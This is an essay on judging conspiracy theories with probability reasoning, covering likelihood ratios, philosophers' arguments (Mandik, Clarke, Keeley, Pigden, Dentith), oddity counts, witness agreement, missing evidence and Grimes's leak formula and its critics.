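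Self-interest can also make many people act alike without any agreement. If all twelve petrol stations in a town raise their prices on the same morning, the owners may be colluding, or each may be reacting to the same rise in the wholesale price. Suppose the simultaneous rise is 95% likely with collusion and 90% likely without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the rise is very weak evidence of collusion. Now suppose the wholesale price falls and the stations keep their prices up for three months. If that is 80% likely with collusion and 20% likely without it, the ratio is 4, so the delay is stronger evidence of collusion than the simultaneous rise, even though the rise looks more like a conspiracy.

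Showing that a plot would explain some fact is only half of this calculation, because an innocent explanation often fits the same fact just as well.

### When every explanation is a plot

Accident can be ruled out as an explanation for Litvinenko's death, because polonium-210 doesn't get into a teapot by mistake. Experts at the British inquiry estimated that the dose cost anywhere from $20,000 to tens of millions of dollars, and Dentith points out that there were easier, faster and cheaper ways to kill Litvinenko. The killers seem to have wanted to send a message, which is what one would expect if the Russian state was punishing a defector.

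But dissidents who wanted to frame Putin would have chosen the same poison for the same reason. The polonium still favours the state somewhat, because a government can get it more easily than a group of exiles can. Dentith adds that Litvinenko had informed for British intelligence, and reportedly for Spain's, so he probably had other enemies with access to a state's resources. The Russian government calls the inquiry's finding an anti-Russian conspiracy theory.

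Choosing between the plots requires facts that are more likely under one than the other. Russia refused to extradite Andrei Lugovoi, one of the two men the inquiry held responsible, but its constitution forbids extraditing citizens, so it would probably have refused either way. Putin's 2015 award of a state honour to Lugovoi is more informative. A president would be unlikely to decorate a man he believed had committed murder to frame him, though he might decorate one he thought Britain had falsely accused.

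### The case for chance

Mandik (2007) argues that a conspiracy theory is never better supported than the verdict that gives *Shit Happens* its title. His argument concerns the beliefs and desires that such theories attribute to people. Suppose a woman leaves a building by the front door. Her desire to leave and her belief that the door is the only exit don't fully explain her action, because she would have stayed if she had also believed that using the door would set off a bomb. Any explanation of what she did therefore assumes many other beliefs, and different sets of beliefs fit the same action. If she leaves with friends, her reasons may also depend on what she thinks they are thinking.

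Mandik applies this to a theory that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) knew about the Oklahoma City bombing plot and planned to foil it at the last moment for the publicity, but lost track of the bombers and then framed McVeigh to hide their failure. Mandik lists ten states of mind that the theory needs, seven in the agents and three in McVeigh. Someone could deny all ten and still account for the known facts by changing other assumptions. We can normally narrow down such possibilities by asking people what they were thinking, but that doesn't help if the theory is that they are lying.

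Mandik's argument is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about secret motives, but not to think that all the stories that fit the facts are equally probable. A jury can be sure that two people robbed a bank together without knowing why either wanted the money, and conspirators leave bank transfers and recordings as well as testimony. Mandik admits that most of the difficulty comes from features that conspiracy theories share with other explanations of what groups did. If the argument works, it undermines ordinary accounts of how wars start, and Mandik is more willing to accept that than most historians would be.

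Some events also can't be coincidences. Pigden notes in *Complots of Mischief* that without a conspiracy, the hijackers of 11 September would have had to board the planes separately and then all have the same idea. Mandik agrees that we know al-Qaeda carried out the attacks, but he doesn't count this as believing a conspiracy theory, because we have evidence and don't need to guess what the secrecy hides. His argument therefore applies only to inferring a hidden plot from little more than a guess about what people wanted.

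Keeley worries that rejecting conspiracy theories means accepting an absurd world in which people "just do things" and nobody is in control. Pigden replies that plots and absurdity are compatible. In the ATF theory, for example, incompetent agents cause a massacre by trying to look good, so believing it offers little reassurance that the world is under control.

### The attribution error

In 2002 the philosopher Steve Clarke offered a psychological reason to be wary of conspiracy theories. People tend to explain others' behaviour too much by character and too little by situation, which psychologists call the "fundamental attribution error". Someone who hears of a car crash may blame a careless driver when the road was wet. In an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, most of the theology students who thought they were late to give a talk walked past a man slumped and groaning in their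 path, even when their talk was about the Good Samaritan. Clarke's example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Elvis Presley's funeral. The usual account explains the funeral by the situation (Presley had died), while the conspiracy theory explains it by the intention of Presley and his helpers to deceive the public.

Pigden answers in mock-Shakespearean verse, through an argument between Clarke and Coriolanus, the Roman general whom two tribunes conspire to bring down. The tribunes knew that Coriolanus wanted to strip them of their power and that they still had time to get his election reversed. Many people who wanted to keep their power would have plotted in that situation, so an explanation that stresses circumstances can itself be a conspiracy theory. Pigden also doubts that circumstances explain as much as Clarke needs. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments,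 about 35% of the participants refused to keep giving what they thought were dangerous electric shocks, while the others obeyed in the same situation.

David Coady objects that belief in the attribution error refutes itself, because it explains much human behaviour by a disposition to commit the error. But one can say that people have a bias without exaggerating its importance. Dentith makes the simpler point that official accounts often depend on intentions too. The official account of Kennedy's death includes both Lee Harvey Oswald's wish to kill him and the fact that the motorcade passed the building where Oswald worked.

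Clarke gave up the claim that conspiracy theories rely too much on character, and by 2006 he was treating the problem as one of believers' psychology. More recently, in *Two problems with the generalist-particularist distinction in the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theory*, he explained why he isn't a generalist. His original warning is still useful when listing rival explanations. A person who tends to overlook circumstances may leave out the explanation in which nobody intended anything, or underestimate how well it fits the evidence, although the bias doesn't change how well it actually fits.

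### Who benefits?

People often argue for a plot by pointing to whoever gained from the event. The encyclopedia, drawing on the philosopher Karl Hepfer, lists suspects who had a plausible motive for killing Kennedy, including the arms industry, the mafia, the Soviet secret service and Fidel Castro. Most of them must be innocent, whoever killed him. Any event that large will benefit many people who had nothing to do with it.

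Suppose outsiders can identify a motive for 95% of guilty parties and 50% of innocent ones. Finding a motive then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which is weak evidence of guilt. Finding none has a ratio of 5% to 50%, or 0.1, which is fairly strong evidence of innocence. This is consistent with Hepfer's advice to doubt a theory if the plotters' goals are unclear or out of character, or if carrying out the plot would not have achieved those goals.

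What people did before an event is usually better evidence than what they gained from it. Many owners would profit from a warehouse fire, but few triple their insurance a month before one.

### Facts that don't fit

Keeley uses the term "errant data" for facts that don't fit an accepted account, and there can be many of them. Jim Keith, whose book questions the official account of the Oklahoma City bombing, lists eleven oddities in McVeigh's behaviour. For example, McVeigh gave a motel his real name although he reportedly had false papers, and he let a police officer walk up to his car although he had a loaded pistol. Keith also argues that none of the ATF's staff were in the building, so the agency must have had a warning.

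Keeley replies that even the best possible theory should not fit all the data, because some of the data will be false. For example, Keith's claim about the ATF is false, since several of its staff were in the building and some were injured. "John Doe #2", the second suspect the FBI first looked for, was probably another mistake. The FBI concluded that a mechanic at the truck rental shop had confused McVeigh's visit with that of an innocent soldier who came in the next day.

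McVeigh really was driving without a licence plate, which seems a strange mistake for a bomber making his escape. But it is also strange for an innocent man, because nearly all innocent drivers have plates, so it gives little reason to prefer one account over the other. Some contradictory facts are much more damaging to an account. When Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died in Malaysia in 2017, North Korea blamed a heart attack, but investigators found the nerve agent VX. Dentith uses this case to show that a contradiction can be reason enough to reject an account.

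Against Keeley, Clarke argued that whether a fact counts as errant depends on the theory one starts from. Coady and Dentith add that every theory has errant facts. The official account of Kennedy's death doesn't explain why some witnesses heard more than three shots, while some theories that the US government carried out the attacks of 11 September can't explain a video in which Osama bin Laden claims responsibility. So a fair comparison includes the errant facts for both theories. Dentith also remarks that a historical explanation with no loose ends was probably fitted to the facts afterwards.

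### The umbrella man

It had rained in Dallas early on 22 November 1963, but the sky was clear by the time Kennedy's motorcade arrived. Near where the bullets hit him, a man stood by the road with an open black umbrella. Some critics of the official account thought he was signalling to the gunmen, and others thought the umbrella had fired a poisoned dart.

In 1978 a Dallas man named Louie Steven Witt told a committee of the House of Representatives that the umbrella was his and that he had brought it to heckle President Kennedy. The umbrella was a reference to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler and was famous for carrying one. Kennedy's father had supported Chamberlain while ambassador in London, and Witt had heard that the family was sensitive about it.

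Hardly anyone would have guessed this. Josiah Thompson, a philosopher turned private detective who wrote an early book on the assassination, said in a 2011 film by Errol Morris that nobody can think up all the innocent explanations for a fact that looks sinister. People who can't imagine why a harmless man would hold up an umbrella conclude that no harmless man would, so they greatly underestimate how likely the umbrella is if the man was innocent. They also tend to overestimate how likely it is if there was a plot. A gunman with a clear view of the car doesn't need a signal, so few plots to shoot a president would include a man with an umbrella.

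### How many oddities to expect

A much-studied event leaves a record of thousands of details. Suppose investigators check 5,000 of them, and 1 in 500 looks odd purely by chance. They should then expect ten oddities even if nothing sinister happened. Suppose a competent plot would leave two more, making twelve. The chance of finding exactly *k* oddities when one expects *m* is roughly

*mᵏ* × *e*⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!

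which is the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events. For ten oddities it gives 12.5% without a plot and 10.5% with one. The likelihood ratio is 0.84, so finding ten oddities is slight evidence against the plot.

| Oddities found | Likelihood ratio for the plot |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 5.2 |

Even fifteen oddities would only double the odds of a plot, and chance alone would produce between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. Checking more details doesn't make the plot easier to detect. With 50,000 details, one should expect 100 oddities by chance and 102 with the plot, so finding 100 would multiply the odds by 0.98. Because more checking turns up more chance oddities, the most thoroughly investigated events have the longest lists of them, whatever happened. A careless plot that left twenty extra traces among the 5,000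 details would be easier to detect, but then finding only ten oddities would lower its odds by a factor of about 8,000.

Counting oddities gives a forged document no more weight than an umbrella. A detail that would almost never occur without a plot deserves its own likelihood ratio, though that ratio may be smaller than it seems. Some people find it suspicious that the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September struck the building's only reinforced section. The building has five sections, so a plane that struck one at random would have about a 20% chance of hitting that one. Even if plotters were certain to aim there, the ratio would be only 5, and that ignores other features of the attack that might have seemed suspicious had they turned out differently.

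### Selected evidence

This calculation needs the number of details searched, and people who present a list of strange facts seldom give it. A reader who sees only the ten oddest facts out of 5,000 can easily think the whole record is that odd.

Dentith points out that everyone who explains anything selects evidence. Historians leave out most of what they know, partly to keep the story readable and partly because most of it is irrelevant. Selection is misleading when it suggests a conclusion that the full record wouldn't support. Dentith's example is a member of a hiring committee who says that a candidate was the best qualified without mentioning a bribe. Governments also mislead in this way. Britain and the United States left out evidence against their claim that Iraq still had a programme to build weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

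Dentith is right that conspiracy theorists aren't the only people who select evidence that suits them, but a reader still has to decide how much a selected list is worth. Such a list supports a claim only to the extent that someone would be more likely to be able to compile one if the claim were true than if it were false. For an event as closely studied as Kennedy's assassination, someone could almost certainly do so either way, so the existence of a list is almost no evidence. It helps to look at the full record where it is public, or to ask what an equally determined search would have found in favour of a rival explanation. Dentith warns that public records discourage misleading selection only if the people caught doing it face consequences.

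### Copies and unanimous witnesses

Evidence from several sources is worth more than evidence from one only if the sources are at least partly independent. If five witnesses independently report seeing a man leave a building, and each report is four times as likely if he was there as if he wasn't, the five reports together are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024, times as likely if he was there. If four of the witnesses are only repeating what the fifth told them, the reports together are still only four times as likely. Similarly, a hundred websites that quote the same anonymous insider count as one source, as do ten newspapers that print the same agency report.

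Complete agreement can even count against a claim. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. They drew on experiments in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present, and estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then supposed that a few line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect is the only one who fits the description, and that in those 90% of witnesses choose him whether or not he is guilty. Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, their model gives these probabilities when every witness picks the suspect:

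| Witnesses, all agreeing | No line-ups biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 59% |

If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. With a fair line-up and a guilty suspect, ten witnesses would all choose him about once in 700 times, so when all ten do, a biased line-up becomes a serious possibility. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule under which the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict.

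The result depends on honest witnesses often being wrong. Ten people who agree that a building has burned down are not suspicious, because honest people would hardly ever disagree about it. The model also assumes that a biased line-up misleads every witness alike, and its rates of bias are guesses, though Gunn and colleagues suspect that the true rate is higher than 1%. The same reasoning applies to any side of a dispute. If twenty witnesses to a confused night-time shooting give identical accounts, they may have compared notes or been coached, whether the accounts support the police or accuse them.

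### Predictions that come true

Anyone can adjust a theory to fit facts that are already known, so the best evidence for a theory is usually a fact that it predicted before anyone had looked. Clarke took this idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who called a research programme progressive if it keeps making successful new predictions and degenerating if its defenders only repair it to fit new facts. Clarke considers the Watergate conspiracy theory progressive because the journalists who pursued it correctly predicted how the people involved would behave. The theory that Presley faked his death produced no such successful predictions. If it were true, one might expect his relatives to behave strangely, but nobody confirmed that they did.

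The White House tapes were such a test. In June 1973 John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, told a Senate committee that Nixon had taken part in the cover-up, and Nixon denied it. A few weeks later another former aide revealed that Nixon had secretly recorded his conversations. The two accounts implied very different things about what was on the tapes, and neither man could now change his story to fit them. When the recordings came out, they confirmed the substance of Dean's testimony, though he had got some details wrong.

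According to *When conspiracy theorists win*, from Clarke's university, Charles Sturt, a later study of his argues that people first dismissed theories such as the accepted account of Watergate as "just conspiracy theories". A new theory may have no successful predictions because nobody has tested it yet. Pigden makes a similar point in an imagined exchange in which Clarke calls Coriolanus's suspicion of the tribunes degenerate. Coriolanus replies that his theory can't have failed a test that nobody has run. Nobody has yet questioned the go-betweens who would have carried the tribunes' orders to the crowd, and if they deny carrying them, he should begin to doubt his theory.

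A successful prediction is weak evidence if it was vague or if many people were guessing. "Something big will happen this month" comes true nearly every month. If 1,000 people each make a specific prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten of them will be right, and those are the ones the public will hear about. Scorzato (2025) argues in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that a crazy theory can predict an unlikely event by luck, so predictions count only when the assumptions behind them are good. If a theory starts with odds of one in a million, one correct prediction of an event that had a 1% chance still leaves it very unlikely.

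### When there is little evidence

The evidence for a conspiracy claim often consists of a motive, an odd detail and an official who won't comment. If that evidence is, taken together, twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a claim that started at 10% rises to 18%, and one that started at 1% rises to about 2%. Someone who ends up much more confident than that has probably counted the same fact twice or overlooked an innocent explanation. When the evidence is this weak, the claim's probability has to stay near where it started, even if the official account is also unconvincing. Doubts about the official account raise the probability of all its rivals, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so it is sensible to reserve some probability for those.

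The most useful test is the one whose expected result differs most between the rival explanations. In the case of the contaminated tap water, the chemical plant had a 50% chance of being the source. Suppose the other possible sources are a disused airfield and an old dry-cleaner's, both upstream of the plant. The campaigner wants to test the soil under the plant, but that would probably find solvent even if the plant isn't the source, because factories that use a solvent tend to spill a little. Testing a well between the plant and the upstream sites is more useful, since the water there should be clean if the plant is the source and contaminated if it isn't.

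| Test | Chance of this result if the plant is the source | Chance if it isn't | Probability that the plant is the source, if this is the result | Probability, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the plant's soil | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Clean well upstream | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

The soil test is more likely to please the campaigner, since it would find solvent 75% of the time, but finding it would barely change the odds. The well test would come close to settling where the solvent came from, but it has no bearing on what the managers or the regulator knew. A clean well would therefore raise the probability of the whole accusation (that the plant leaked, the managers knew and hid it, and the regulator kept quiet) from 6% to only 11%.

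## What missing evidence and the absence of leaks show

Doubters of a conspiracy theory often point out that nobody has found evidence for it, or that someone would have talked by now, and believers often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Which side has the better argument depends on how likely the evidence was to come to light if the theory were true.

### How likely a search was to succeed

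Suppose there is a 30% chance that the managers of a chemical plant knew it was leaking, and an 80% chance that their emails would show it if they did. An investigator reads the emails and finds nothing. Out of 100 such investigations, the managers would have known in 30, and the investigator would find no evidence in 6 of those. In the other 70, there would be nothing to find. The investigator would therefore find nothing in 76 cases, and the managers would have known in 6 of them, so the chance that they knew falls from 30% to about 8%.

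The likelihood ratio is 0.2, because an empty search is 20% likely if the managers knew and certain if they didn't. If the managers had chosen which emails to hand over, the search might have had only a 10% chance of success, and finding nothing would have lowered the probability from 30% to 28%. A second search as good as the first would lower the probability from 8% to under 2%, but only if it covered new material, since reading the same emails again would add almost nothing.

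In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, answered a reporter's question about weapons of mass destruction by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This was a reasonable point about Iraq, because United Nations inspectors had been out of the country for more than three years. After the invasion, a team of more than a thousand people searched for well over a year and found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles, which was very good evidence that there were none.

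A search can also look thorough when it isn't. The SEC examined Bernard Madoff's business several times and missed the fraud, partly because its staff never checked with an outside party whether his trades had taken place. A search like that is almost as likely to find nothing when there is a fraud as when there isn't.

### Mature theories

Keeley is most suspicious of "mature" theories, which people go on believing although investigators have found nothing in their favour. His main example is the theory that ATF agents knew about the Oklahoma City bombing in advance. Believers usually explain the lack of evidence by distrusting the investigators as well. Keeley thinks that people who stop trusting the institutions that gather evidence also lose the grounds for many ordinary beliefs, because most people, scientists included, have never done the experiments behind the scientific theories they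 accept.

Early in an investigation, evidence may be missing because nobody has looked for it yet. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, says that ruling out a conspiracy at that point can be as unreasonable as assuming one. But if there was a plot, investigators are less likely to have found nothing the longer they look.

A theory matures as people search for evidence, not just as time passes. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, notes that the ATF theory was only about four years old when Keeley called it mature, while some claims about Covid-19 seemed mature within months. Dentith concludes that maturity justifies only a "weak" suspicion, which helps people decide what to investigate first but doesn't show that a theory is false. That understates the effect of searching, which can also make a theory less probable. One good search of the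 managers' emails lowered the probability of the accusation from 30% to 8%.

Keeley expects believers in a mature theory to accuse more and more people, but Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that they don't always have to. Ross imagines a small group in the CIA arranging Kennedy's assassination. Allen Dulles, a former director of the agency, sat on the Warren Commission, which investigated the killing, and he could have steered the other members without telling them anything. Ross doesn't believe this story but thinks it shows that a plot can stay small. Such a story needs one person who could control what the whole investigation saw, however, and Dulles didn't run the FBI, which did most of the Commission's investigating.

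### The traces a plot leaves

Boudry also gives a reason to expect evidence of any elaborate plot. The philosopher David Lewis observed that a single event usually has many separate effects, and that a few of them are enough to work out what happened. Carol Cleland, a philosopher of science, used this to explain why the perfect crime is so difficult. A burglar who wipes away one footprint still has to deal separately with the other footprints, the fingerprints and the disturbed dust. Conspirators have even more to hide, because several people have to make and carry out plans over time.

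Suppose a plot leaves 20 independent traces, each with a 10% chance of reaching an investigator. The chance that all 20 stay hidden is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 traces it is about 0.5%, and with three it is about 73%. Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence against an elaborate plot but weak evidence against a simple one. Traces aren't always independent, though. One official can shred twenty documents kept in the same cabinet, but not the copies that a bank or a phone company holds.

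Boudry's example is the 11 September attacks. Beforehand, the CIA and the FBI together held enough information to uncover al-Qaeda's plot, but they didn't share it, and traces of a plot are no use unless somebody puts them together. Once investigators knew what to look for, they identified al-Qaeda within hours, and the CIA's director told President George W. Bush that evening that it was responsible.

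If the US government had brought down the towers with explosives, as the rival theory claims, the plot should have left far more traces. According to demolition experts, preparing a large building takes weeks or months, and Boudry estimates that the job would have needed dozens or even hundreds of people. No employee or visitor noticed anything, and nobody has confessed or produced a document, although thousands of people badly want to find such evidence. The philosopher Lee Basham, who doesn't endorse the theory, thinks a much smaller team could have done it. But a smaller team would have had to work for longer in offices full of people.

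Boudry admits that this reasoning could be circular, because anyone who says complicated plots always leave visible traces may be generalising from the plots that were exposed. This is a serious objection to any estimate of how often plots are exposed, but a weaker one to the claim about the towers, because we know how demolition crews work from thousands of jobs that nobody tried to hide.

Boudry also expects a lack of leaks to be weaker evidence against a conspiracy in a dictatorship, where the government can frighten witnesses and shut down newspapers. In a democracy, a witness has less to fear and may become famous for speaking out. Missing evidence can therefore be a strong reason to doubt an alleged plot in Denmark but hardly any reason to doubt one in North Korea.

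### A formula for leaks

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a secret can last is Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, considered only leaks from inside a plot and ignored the chance that outsiders might uncover it. The formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

where L is the chance that the plot has come out after t years, N is the number of people in on it, and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The term exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

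If each of N people has a chance p of leaking in a given year, the chance that all of them keep quiet that year is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this probability as the average number of leaks a year and uses the Poisson distribution to calculate the chance of no leak in t years. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak in t years.

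To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting internet users' data. The Tuskegee study ended after Peter Buxtun, a health service employee, went to the press. The chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory before the scandal became public. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved the formula for p.

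| Case | People | Years until exposure | Chance that one person leaks in a year (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (about 1 in 244,000) |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ (about 1 in 238,000) |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 4,100) |

Grimes then used the lowest of the three leak rates, which favors the plotters. For a faked moon landing, he assumed a plot of 411,000 people, NASA's peak employment in 1965. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 81%, and the chance of exposure passes 95% after about 3.7 years. If the eight largest drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, the chance of exposure would pass 95% after about 3.2 years. For a plot confined to the World Health Organization and the main US public health agency, with 22,000 staff combined, that would take about 35 years.

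The original paper's equation had an error: when the number of plotters shrank over time, the calculated chance that the plot had already been exposed could fall, which is impossible. In *Correction* (2016), published five weeks later, Grimes replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for a constant number of plotters, including the 3.7-year estimate for a moon-landing hoax, didn't change.

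Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the corrected formula to claims that the pandemic was a hoax or that 5G phone signals caused the disease. If ten large telecoms companies were hiding the effects of 5G, the chance of exposure would reach 95% in 20 weeks. Reaching the same chance would take 45 weeks if drug companies were hiding a hoax, and 740 weeks, or about 14 years, if public health bodies were acting alone.

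### Testing the formula

Grimes concludes that plots of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but the formula doesn't support this at the value of p he chose. Here is the chance of exposure after 25 years:

| People in the plot | At the lowest p (PRISM) | At the highest p (FBI laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99% |
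| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

At the lowest p, a plot of 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure, but at the highest p it would almost certainly be exposed within 25 years. For plots of 100,000 people, the formula predicts exposure in all three cases. For plots of 100 or 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on which case one picks.

All three cases are also secrets that came out. Suppose there were ten programmes like PRISM and only one came to light within six years. The chance of exposure in that time would be 10% instead of 50%, and p would be about a seventh of Grimes's figure. A faked moon landing would then stay secret for about 14 years instead of 3.7, which is still far too short for the hoax theory. But the chance that a plot of 1,000 people would come out in 25 years would fall from 10% to 1.5%. Ross thinks p can't feasibly be estimated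 at present, because the plots that stay hidden may have more disciplined members or use worse threats. The estimate that two in three corporate frauds go undetected came from a sudden burst of scrutiny, and nobody has had a comparable chance to look at government secrets.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the size of an institution is almost no guide to how many people know its secrets. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff. Grimes admits that far fewer would have known, and says he used the total because a larger number gives a lower p, which favours the plotters. But he also counts everyone at NASA, where a larger number works against the plotters.

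Hagen suggests that only a few hundred people need have known enough to reveal a faked moon landing. If 300 people knew, and p is Grimes's lowest figure, the formula gives about a 7% chance that the secret would have come out between 1969 and 2026. However, that value of p is based on the NSA's whole staff, while the 300 counts only the people who knew. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, p was 100 times higher, and the chance that the hoaxers' secret would have come out rises to more than 99%. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many of its staff were aware of PRISM, so we can't tell which answer is correct.

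Plotters may not be the right people to count. Dentith points out that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst weren't conspirators, but had discovered what others were doing. Hagen fairly replies that they were all insiders, but then N should be the number of people in a position to find out. At an agency that keeps its projects separate, that could be a small fraction of the staff. In the Tuskegee study, anyone who read the medical journals where the doctors published their results could have found out.

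Hagen also rejects the 25 years Grimes uses for Tuskegee. Grimes started counting in 1947, when doctors withheld penicillin from the men, but the deception began in 1932. Using 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and a moon landing hoax would then last 4.6 years in Grimes's model instead of 3.7. Hagen regards the Tuskegee case as a simple proof that Grimes is wrong, because if 6,700 people can keep a secret for 40 years, we can't safely dismiss an alleged plot that is no larger and no older. But one long-lived secret shows only that such secrets are possible, not how often they occur.

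The formula also wrongly uses a probability as the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't be greater than 1, so leaks can't average more than one a year, however many people know. Even if everyone on Earth were in on a plot, the chance of exposure by this formula would take three years to reach 95%. In the paper on Covid-19, Grimes measured time in weeks, which raised the limit to one leak a week. With the same people and practically the same p, the drug companies' 45 weeks would have been about three years under the yearly version. The flaw makes very large plots look easier to keep secret, so correcting it makes them even less plausible.

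Ross adds that the formula treats every year and every person as independent. But someone who has kept a secret for twenty years is probably better at it than the average recruit, so the yearly risk should fall over time. People in a plot also affect one another. A threatening boss can keep a whole department quiet, and one person who talks may encourage others to.

### Leaks that came to nothing

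Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a plot. Hagen shows that this wasn't true even of the cases Grimes used. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said the phone company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who worked at the NSA, also raised the alarm, and the government prosecuted Drake. These reports had little effect until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun complained about the Tuskegee study repeatedly before he succeeded in exposing it. A group of black professionals also sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and got no response.

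Famous crimes also attract confessions that few people believe. Lloyd Jowers, a restaurant owner in Memphis, said that he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and that government agencies were involved. In 1999 a jury in a civil case brought by King's family agreed that there had been a conspiracy, but the Justice Department investigated Jowers's story and rejected it. E. Howard Hunt, one of the Watergate conspirators, said on his deathbed that he had been marginally involved in a plot to kill Kennedy. Hagen claims only that a confession isn't enough to establish a conspiracy, not that these confessions are true.

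"Someone would have talked" is therefore the wrong test for a famous event, because someone nearly always has. A better test is whether anyone has come forward with proof, such as documents, recordings or details that investigators could check. One of Hagen's examples is that several insiders had spoken about the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did. If an alleged plot is much larger and no credible insider has ever spoken about it, that silence is still evidence against it.

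Basham argues that the more powerful a group is, the better it should be at controlling information and at discrediting or removing anyone who talks. He also thinks that some stories are so "toxic" that editors won't run them, and that reporters know this and don't try. The Katyn massacre is one such case of controlled information. In 1943 German troops announced that they had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn in Russia. The Soviet government blamed the Germans, and didn't admit until 1990 that its own secret police had shot the men. But the denial worked mainly inside the Soviet bloc, where governments controlled the press. A committee of the US Congress had blamed the Soviets by 1952. For Basham's argument to explain silence everywhere, the group would need similar power over its rivals and enemies.

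### Who would gain by talking

Pigden suggests asking whether an alleged conspiracy is "defectible", meaning that its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. If it has been defectible for a long time and nobody has defected, it probably doesn't exist. Competition authorities use the same idea against cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses.

This improves on counting the people involved, because a thousand frightened people may be less likely to talk than ten people with nothing to lose. Dentith objects that the risks and rewards of talking change over time. An official who helped one president play down a pandemic would probably suffer for revealing it while that president was in office, but might benefit from revealing it under the next one. Some plotters may also threaten to kill anyone who talks. So a theory's critics have to show that someone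 who knew enough could have talked safely and benefited from it, and for long enough to matter.

Pigden's test can also mislead if it counts only money and fame as rewards. Dentith describes the rewards of Snowden's defection as greater than its drawbacks, but Snowden fled to Russia and faced criminal charges at home. He seems to have acted mainly out of conscience, and Buxtun and Whitehurst also had little to gain. A plot that harms innocent people is therefore more likely to lose members than one that only makes its members rich, even if the penalties for talking are the same.

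### What size and duration do show

Hagen accepts that, other things being equal, a larger plot is more likely to come out. In Grimes's formula, the risk of exposure for all but the largest plots depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A thousand people keeping a secret for ten years run about the same risk as 500 people keeping it for twenty. Exposure becomes more likely than not at about 170,000 person-years with his lowest p and about 2,800 with his highest. If Ross is right that people who have kept quiet for years tend to go on doing so, extra people add more risk than extra years.

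People outside a plot matter at least as much as those inside it. Critics said that a secret might be known only to a few, and Grimes replied in the Covid-19 paper that this can't work for scientific claims, because other scientists would check them. His reply is convincing where outsiders can collect their own data. Hagen notes that Soviet astronomers tracked the first moon landing. They had strong reason to expose a fake, so their silence is better evidence than any calculation about NASA's staff. Even if American officials had hidden a link between vaccines and autism, they couldn't have altered Denmark's health records. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no more autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who hadn't.

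Grimes's reply is much less convincing when only the accused can see the data. Hagen asks why all eight drug companies would have to know about a cancer cure that a few scientists at one company found and their managers buried. Outsiders can't check an experiment they have never heard of, so Grimes's calculation doesn't rule out this smaller conspiracy. Other reasons to doubt it are that a company could make a fortune by selling the cure and that researchers elsewhere might find it independently.

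The absence of leaks also has to be weighed together with the rest of the evidence. Grimes's figure of about 5% for a climate hoax with 405,000 members is a likelihood, the chance that such a hoax would still be secret. Ross misreads it as the chance that the hoax is real. If the probability of a hoax were 1% before considering the absence of leaks, that absence would lower it to about 0.05%.

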